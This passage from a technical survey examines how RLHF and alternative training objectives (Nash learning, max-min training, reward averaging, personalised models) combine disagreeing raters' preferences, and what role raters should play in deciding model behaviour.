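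In an example with k = 5, 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The average utility is about 0.025 for the special answer and 0.010 for any other.

When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the small group picks the special answer almost every time, while the large group very slightly favors the ordinary one, so the vote splits 50–50. Comparisons between two ordinary answers also split 50–50, because nobody prefers either one. Since every pair looks tied, no method can do better than picking an answer at random. With 100 answers, the pick would be wrong 99% of the time and deliver about 40% of the achievable utility.

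More raters would not help, since each would only add another coin toss. In Gölz and colleagues' formulas, the error from limited data shrinks as the number of raters grows, but the distortion bound does not change.

The bound also implies that a better pooling rule could remove only part of the pooling error. At k = 10, RLHF has a distortion of at least 8.0 even without a KL limit, while no pooling rule can guarantee a distortion below 5.0 with one comparison per person.

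A method could in principle do better if each person made several comparisons. Someone who picks the special answer over one alternative will probably pick it over others too, and a method could look for such patterns. RLHF doesn't, because it ignores which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues proved that the bound still applies to RLHF and to any other method that gives little weight to an answer that loses every majority vote.

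### What repeated labels add

An 80–20 vote can arise in several ways. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which of them a developer could distinguish by asking the same rater twice or offering a "no preference" option.

| Explanation of an 80–20 vote | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts an earlier choice | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
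| Two camps with fixed views | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers, picking the winner 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% always pick the winner and 40% have no preference | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Anonymous single votes give only the table's second column, which is the same in every row. Repeated labels from the same rater supply the third. The gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves measures lasting differences between people. This gap is 32 percentage points for the two camps and zero when everyone wavers in the same way.

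Having the same raters label the same comparison again would also show whether a 70–30 vote comes from a dissenting minority or from 100 people who all waver. Two raters disagree 42% of the time in both cases, but only people who waver would sometimes change their answers.

The calculation assumes that a rater's second choice is independent of the first, given the rater's views. People who remember what they chose may repeat it to be consistent, which would make an unsure rater appear to have a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues also tested their method only on simulated data. At the settings they simulated, their mathematical guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated labels for a single pair of answers, but the simulations used at most 64.

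Asking raters to label the same comparison twice can show that dissent is real, but not how much it matters. In both populations that voted 80–20 on the Pell Grant information, everyone would give the same answer twice, so the repeated labels would look the same in both.

### Correcting for variance

When raters do waver, their choices carry some information about strength of preference. Shirali and colleagues use it to correct DPO. Let Δ be the difference in value that one rater sees between two answers, and Δ̄ its average over raters. The share of raters who choose the first answer is approximately

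σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and Var(Δ) measures how much raters differ. DPO uses only the first term, as if all raters saw the same difference. The second term moves the predicted vote towards 50–50 when raters disagree, so a close vote no longer has to mean that the two answers are almost equally good.

The researchers also prove that the usual estimation methods cannot recover the variance from anonymous data. Two labels per rater are enough, even if they are for different pairs of answers. A model trained on many such pairs of labels predicts how likely one person is to make both choices. When given the same comparison twice, it estimates how much the chance of choosing an answer varies between raters. A dataset that records rater identities can therefore support the correction without new labels.

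In the simulation with 40 answers around a circle, the corrected version favoured answers near the two outer favourites instead of the middle one. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends moved the policy further toward those answers.

The correction can also make the estimate worse, because the variance doesn't show which side has the stronger preferences. For the Pell Grant vote with k = 1, fitting the corrected formula from a starting point of equal rewards gives −0.55, which is further from the true average of +1.2 than the uncorrected −0.34. The disagreement makes the formula widen the majority's lead, but the vote was close because a few students cared so much.

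### Labels from every rater type

If every rater type labels every pair and each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can recover average utility exactly. Shirali and colleagues do this by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree.

This works because the odds multiply across types. Each type chooses the first answer with odds exp(Δ), so the odds that all types choose the first answer, rather than all choosing the second, are exp(sum of Δ). These odds therefore depend on the total difference in value, which is the average difference times the number of types.

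Suppose a panel for the Pell Grant question has one rater from each of five equally common types, four that value the information at −1 and one that values it at +10. The values sum to 6, so unanimous panels favour the information by e⁶, or about 400 to 1, even though it wins only 41.5% of individual votes. But only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, and none would be if raters always picked the answer they valued more.

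Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, no loss of a certain kind can use the other 189 panels and still lead to the right policy given enough data, because it would have to discard every split vote. The result covers any loss that trains the policy directly on the votes and uses the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

A test of the unanimous-vote loss on Llama-3-8B again used three simulated types who cared only about length. The table shows how often the trained models ranked two answers in the same order as average utility.

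| Model | One random type labels each pair | All three types agree on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both improved by 4.3 percentage points. But the researchers kept every pair of answers in this test, redrawing choices from the simulated types until all three agreed. Human raters would charge for every extra round, and those with firm views would never agree. The comparison therefore shows the value of better labels, not what a developer would gain from the same labelling budget.

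A more practical approach is to fit a separate reward model to each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses the split votes too, but it requires training and storing several models. It also assumes that all types are equally decisive. A group that chooses more reliably gets larger reward gaps, so it would seem to care more even if it only paid closer attention.

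The developer also needs to know who belongs to which type. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes an attempt to infer this from each person's choices. Assuming two types gave better results than standard RLHF, but performance got worse with three or five. The paper suggests that each group then had too little data, or that the algorithm settled on a poor grouping. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate hidden groups, and that developers need ternary or richer feedback.

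### Recruiting more varied raters

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, and many later datasets also record little about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tried to change this by recruiting 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked about values and controversial topics, and linked every rating to a pseudonymous identity and a profile of the rater.

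With profiles like these, a developer can correct an unrepresentative pool without recruiting more raters. If poorer students make up 10% of raters and 20% of users, the developer can match the users' proportions by weighting each poorer student's comparison 2.25 times as heavily as a richer student's. In the Pell Grant example, that would move the reward from −0.65 to −0.34.

Giving poorer students even more weight could also offset the pooling error. The reward would turn positive once they made up about 32% of the pool. But the developer would first have to know that these students care enough to justify the extra weight, and comparisons don't provide that information.

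Recruiting varied raters also achieves little if all the answers they see are alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as more traditional or more secular ones, or an emphasis on security or self-expression. In every country, their choices varied widely.

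The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers were almost always secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith can't express that preference if all four replies are secular.

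In training experiments based on PRISM's data, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards each of these values with four methods, including DPO. All the methods did poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models. They did much better when a single model was instructed to write four candidate answers together, representing diverse values. That instruction had raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

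The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from raters in the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its prompts have at least ten raters each, so researchers can see how raters disagree about the same answers. Raters also explained 44% of their choices.

These experiments trained models towards one chosen value at a time. They show that varied answers make it possible to learn what different people want, but they don't show whom a policy would serve if a developer pooled all the comparisons. A standard reward fitted to Community Alignment would still follow the Borda count. The toxicity results of Ali and colleagues suggest that the method of combining ratings can matter more than the choice of raters.

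### Discarding inconsistent raters

Developers can also try to improve the data by removing raters who seem unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They looked at cases where the same person had rated very similar items. The scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of these cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is.

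One PRISM participant saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, but rated a reworded version of the same request at 0.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so filtering made the remaining pool stricter. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

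Filtering changed 18.6% of verdicts, but that doesn't show the new verdicts are better. Raters who give nearly every prompt a high harm score have little room to contradict themselves, so a consistency test may favour strict raters over lenient ones. Some of the raters removed may simply have considered the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

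### Telling a dissenter from a careless rater

Many methods judge raters by how often they agree with others rather than with themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, for example, assumes that every comparison has one true preference and infers it from the votes. It then scores raters by how often they match that preference, gives higher-scoring raters more influence, and repeats the process until the scores settle.

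Suppose one rater sincerely disagrees with the majority on three comparisons in ten, and another shares the majority's views but carelessly picks the other option three times in ten. Both match the inferred truth about 70% of the time, so both get roughly the same score. The method would therefore reduce the influence of a consistent minority along with that of careless raters.

The method also removes many disputed comparisons from training by classifying them as ties. On MultiPref, the share of pairs classified as ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% with standard DPO to 38.3% with the full method, but only to 35.8% without the step that estimates reliability and identifies ties.

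The improvement may come more from dropping disputed pairs than from identifying careless raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each rating, so the researchers used the rating's position in the record in place of the rater's identity, and the win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. As with RE-PO, the benchmark doesn't show which raters would prefer the new answers.

Asking raters to justify their choices can help distinguish dissent from carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined posts that some raters had labelled hateful and others merely offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decision. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two raters had in common more than half of the words that either had highlighted. Highlights overlapped about as much between raters who disagreed about the label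 as between raters who agreed, so most of those who disagreed had probably read the post carefully and differed over what counts as hateful.

The study concerns hate speech classifiers, not RLHF, and each post had only three raters. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to tell real differences from mistakes in any particular case.

Repeated labels are a more direct test, because a committed dissenter will usually make the same choice again, while a careless rater often won't. But consistency doesn't prove that a rater understood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who take "helpful" to mean "informative" and raters who take it to mean "emotionally supportive" can both be consistent.

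Inconsistency can also be informative. In the Pell Grant example with k = 1, richer students choose the information 26.9% of the time because they hardly mind it. Suppose every student judges the pair twice and the developer drops everyone who contradicts themselves. This removes 39% of the richer students and almost none of the poorer ones, so the poorer students' share of the pool rises from 20% to 29%. But the share of comparisons the information wins falls from 41.5% to 37.6%, because the filter removes most of the richer students who chose it at least once.

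## Training objectives that weigh disagreeing raters differently

To change whose preferences a policy serves, a developer has to train it on a different objective, because adding comparisons or raters does not change how the existing objective combines their preferences. Most alternative objectives need data that ordinary preference datasets lack.

The example of the ten people and the poems shows how much the results can differ. The table assumes hard optimisation, no influence from the reference policy and, for objectives that compare people's values, a common scale for those values.

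| Objective | Data it needs | Resulting policy | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (RLHF) | Anonymous comparisons | Frank | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Nash learning | Anonymous comparisons | Frank | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Following a random rater | Each rater's preferences | Frank 60%, encouraging 40% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Max-min training | Comparisons linked to raters | Encouraging 86%, tactful 14% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
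| Average of separate rewards | Comparisons linked to raters | Tactful | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Personalised models | The same, plus each user's type | Frank for the six, encouraging for the four | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each answer a single score, it can represent cyclic majority preferences, where most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

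Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each draws an answer to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its answer. The aim is to find the π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. Both sides have the same options, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any rival.

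The preference model learns from the same anonymous comparisons as a reward model. With enough data, its estimate for two answers doesn't depend on which other answers are in the sample. Adding the non-committal reply to the poem example moved the tactful answer into first place under a pooled reward, but the Nash policy would still give the frank answer. That stability is a disadvantage here, because the tactful answer has the higher average utility.

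Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, with the preference model's estimate as the reward. They tested this on summaries, using a large language model as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons, while a version trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8%. They say they didn't design the experiment to show that either approach is superior. Because the test used a single judge, its results also can't show how the method treats people who disagree.

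As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, a KL penalty gives the game a unique solution. For two answers, if a share p of raters prefers y₁, that solution works out as

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((p − ½) / β)

If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the reference policy is even and β = 0.1, the Nash policy gives the majority's answer 73% of the time, compared with 98% under RLHF. The Nash policy favors the majority less because its payoff is a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, while a reward gap can be any size. But at β = 0.01, the Nash policy also gives the majority's answer almost every time.

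### When a Nash policy mixes its answers

Without a KL limit, Nash learning is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery over the options beats it on average. If one option beats every other by majority vote, the rule always picks it, so when raters split 51–49 between two answers, it always gives the majority's answer.

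The lottery mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three rater types, each with only one firm preference. The first prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the first type makes up 30% of raters and the others 35% each, the Nash policy gives y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30%. A pooled reward is slightly higher for y₁, so optimising hard for it produces only y₁.

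Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with diverse preferences. That is true in this example, but the policy varies its responses because the preferences form a circle. Disagreement alone doesn't produce a mixture. The ten people with poems disagree sharply, yet the Nash policy for them is always frank.

### Why Nash learning has the best worst case

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Their proof reuses an inequality from the proof of the RLHF bound that limits how often an answer can win given its average utility. S is the steepest slope of the logistic function, and s is its average slope between zero and k.

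Let π* be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including π*. Therefore

0 ≤ P(π_Nash preferred to π*) − ½ ≤ k · [S · U(π_Nash) − s · U(π*)]

and so U(π*) / U(π_Nash) is at most S/s. This matches the loss that no method can avoid. The RLHF bound squares the same factor, but Nash learning incurs it only once because the Nash policy faces the best policy directly.

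The guarantee also holds under a KL limit, where the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially. In the example with 18 people in 100,000, a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons, so the Nash policy would almost always give a. The majority would then no longer get the answer it likes least. The method still has to estimate the 73% from data, and in Gölz and colleagues' bound for limited data, the error grows as the rarest answer becomes rarer.

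None of this protects minorities as such. In the Pell Grant example with k = 1, the information wins 41.5% of comparisons, so a Nash policy without a KL penalty never includes it. The poorer students lose out, as they do under a pooled reward, and average utility also falls. The guarantee only limits the loss in average utility to a certain factor.

### Raising the worst-off group

Max-min training is Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy for the losses they proved a single reward must impose on some groups. It looks for the policy that maximises

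min over groups u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is a reward fitted to group u alone. The data must record which comparisons came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. The researchers start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then refit the models and repeat. With simulated raters from two distinct groups, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The developer still has to decide how many groups there are.

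At each step of policy training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and moves the policy towards that group's preferences. In experiments with Tulu2-7B, the two groups' win rates over the original model averaged 56.6% and 57.2% across three pairs of groups. The second group did far better than it had under a pooled reward when it was a small minority.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the max-min runs appear to have used equal numbers of raters from each group. The second group gained only about four points compared with a pooled reward fitted to equal groups, which could be chance in such a small test.

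*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. In one task, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the other, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions to school mathematics problems and the minority mainly guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score under max-min training and under the paper's own method. A max-min policy trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

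| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: max-min | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training protects a group only as well as the reward model represents its preferences. The error in a group's estimated reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies, so a small group with 1% of the data has about 4.5 times the error of a group with 20%.

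SharedRep-RLHF learns one layer of features from all annotators' comparisons and gives each group its own weighting of them. This helps a small group if its preferences overlap with other groups'. In mathematics it did worse than plain max-min training once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data, presumably because the group had enough data of its own.

The individual scores are probably less certain than the reported errors of about 0.003 imply. Max-min training scored 0.24 in mathematics with a 1% minority but only 0.14 with a 5% minority, perhaps because separate training runs vary a lot. By the minority's standards, SharedRep's answers beat those of the policy trained on true rewards at most 32% of the time, so much of the loss remained. The experiments used automatic scores in place of human judgments throughout, and the researchers assumed that they knew each rater's group.

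### Who counts as worst off

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to max-min training. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so they can't show whether one group is worse off than another.

Suppose each of the four discouraged poets valued every answer four points more. They would make the same choices, but the max-min policy would give the tactful answer 71% of the time instead of 14%, because the four would no longer be so badly off. A developer therefore can't determine from the data which policy is right.

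Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the types' rewards keeps the ranking of answers the same when a constant is added to one type's values. Adding four points to one type's values, for example, raises every answer's weighted average by the same amount. Taking the minimum or multiplying people's utilities together can change the ranking. The researchers treat equal weights as the natural choice but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

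The theorem covers rules that combine the types' rewards for one answer at a time. A developer can avoid its result by choosing a baseline, for example by measuring how much each group gains over the reference policy. That makes "worst off" well defined but changes its meaning to "gained least from training". A group that the reference policy served badly could gain a lot and still have the worst answers. Mukherjee and colleagues instead assume a form of reward that fixes the zero point of each group's reward, so their modelling choice helps decide who counts as worst off.

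### Averaging separate rewards

Fitting a reward to each rater type and averaging the results would serve average utility directly, but strong preferences are hard to measure. In the Pell Grant example with k = 1, poorer students who value the information at +10 would pick the other answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons. But the developer only has to establish that the value is above +4, where the average changes sign. At +4, these students would pick the other answer once in 56 comparisons, so a few hundred comparisons with no such choice would be strong evidence. This works only if the students are no more decisive than k = 1 assumes.

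Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested averaging on real choices by 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. They described each answer by 15 features, estimated how much each rater valued each feature, and averaged these estimates. They then calculated how well the resulting choices would serve each rater.

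The benefits varied widely. Some raters did worse than if the model had picked between the two answers at random, as some also did under a pooled reward. Some raters can therefore lose out even when the average is high and the developer knows who made every choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues added a constraint that each rater's benefit must meet a minimum. They proved that the best policy under this constraint still maximises a weighted average, with extra weight for the raters who would otherwise fall short. On the Community Alignment data, the minimums removed the worst losses, but raising them lowered the average benefit. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of raters, which made everyone else worse off.

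The researchers calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not train a language model. A rater's preferences may also depend on something the 15 features leave out, in which case a floor based on the fitted preferences may not protect the actual rater.

Averaging gives raters a reason to exaggerate, since those who seem to care more have more influence. Following a randomly chosen rater removes that incentive, because the chosen rater gets the best result by having reported honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired. They also proved that the lottery's loss in average utility has no upper limit. In the worst cases, as in the Pell Grant example, a few people care intensely and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite.

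### Personalised models

A personalised model avoids the compromise by giving different people different answers. In the poem example, this raises the average to 8.4, compared with 6.6 for the best single answer. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, giving different groups different coffees gave the worst-served group about 93% of the achievable utility instead of 78%. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's.

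Personalisation requires developers to train and store several reward models or policies, or one that adapts to the user, and small groups again supply little data. Users also have to provide enough information to show what kind of user they are. Shirali and colleagues study a single shared policy partly because that information is often missing.

Some answers have to be the same for everyone even when the model knows its users well. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as examples, where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual taste. A model should not tell users that a false claim is true because they prefer to hear it.

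Other decisions affect several people at once. Besides the language-model data, Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Unlike an assistant's tone, the rule for allocating a kidney can't be tailored to each person's preference. A developer has to combine those preferences, and so must again choose between majorities, averages and floors.

### What raters are there to do

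All these objectives assume that raters' preferences should count, but they may count for different reasons. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, in which case the designers can overrule any rater they disagree with. Raters may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Designers then have a reason to listen even when they disagree, because the raters may know something they don't. Or raters may hold authority, as a representative "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the designers. Coyne argues that this requires the raters to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably has to consent to being bound.

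InstructGPT fits the extension role, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work under the evidence role, because its crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. An example of the authority role is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer decide which groups determine a verdict and in what proportions.

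A 60–40 split means something different in each role, and so does suppressing the 40%.

| Role of the raters | What a 60–40 split means | What would suppress the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some raters misjudged what the designers want | Nothing in the pooling itself; the complaint is about the designers' views |
| Evidence about facts | Some raters are mistaken | Ignoring people who know more, such as those an answer would harm |
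| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Treating the majority's view as everyone's |
| Authority | Two sides of a vote | Excluding people, or discarding their votes because they dissent |

Removing raters who often disagree with the rest can be ordinary quality control if the raters are there to apply the designers' judgement. If they have the authority to decide how the model should behave, it is closer to removing legislators for voting the wrong way. Coyne argues that when RLHF neglects minorities, it is often because developers want to represent the public but treat dissent as noise.

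The roles also help in choosing an objective. Preference matching suits using comparisons as evidence of a community's views, where the proportions matter most. Averaging rewards treats comparisons as evidence of how much people benefit. Nash learning follows majorities, so it suits treating comparisons as authoritative. Max-min training could also suit that role if the public had agreed to put the worst-off first.

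Losing a vote is different from being suppressed, even under authority. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept majority rule when there are many votes on different issues, so that they sometimes win. Under a single pooled reward, the same people could lose on tone, length and politics, and no one would notice unless the developer recorded who they were.

### When to overrule the raters

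The case for overruling raters is clearest on questions of fact, such as Coyne's example of whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. Raters' votes are evidence of the right dose, but a pharmacology reference is better evidence, so a developer who follows the reference wrongs neither the minority nor the majority.

Counting votes helps only if raters tend to be right. If 101 raters each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if a shared misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. In that case, a Nash policy would give the wrong answer, and max-min training would protect the group most attached to that answer.

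Safety questions are harder because when a request could help someone hurt other people, the victims are usually not among the raters. Even a unanimous vote for a helpful answer therefore doesn't settle whether the model should give it. Coyne adds that the extension role keeps responsibility with the developer, which may be desirable when a model causes harm. A developer that claims to follow the public while selecting and correcting its raters would still control the result but appear to share the blame for it.

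But many questions that developers call safety questions are partly about values. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on a community's standards, so Coyne would treat raters as evidence about those standards. On political controversies, Coyne prefers to give raters authority, even over whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. A developer could reasonably let representative raters decide whether the model should discuss the subject, but still refuse to let it name the wrong winner, because their vote can't make a false answer true.

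Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate training data for separate qualities, with raters in a different role for each. Experts might judge accuracy, a representative sample might judge political questions, and the company might set the tone. This would stop raters' preference for a friendly style from affecting judgments of medical accuracy. The scores still have to be combined to train one policy, so someone has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone, or caution relative to helpfulness. Coyne leaves open whether designers or a representative body should set those weights, or whether they should be based on evidence.
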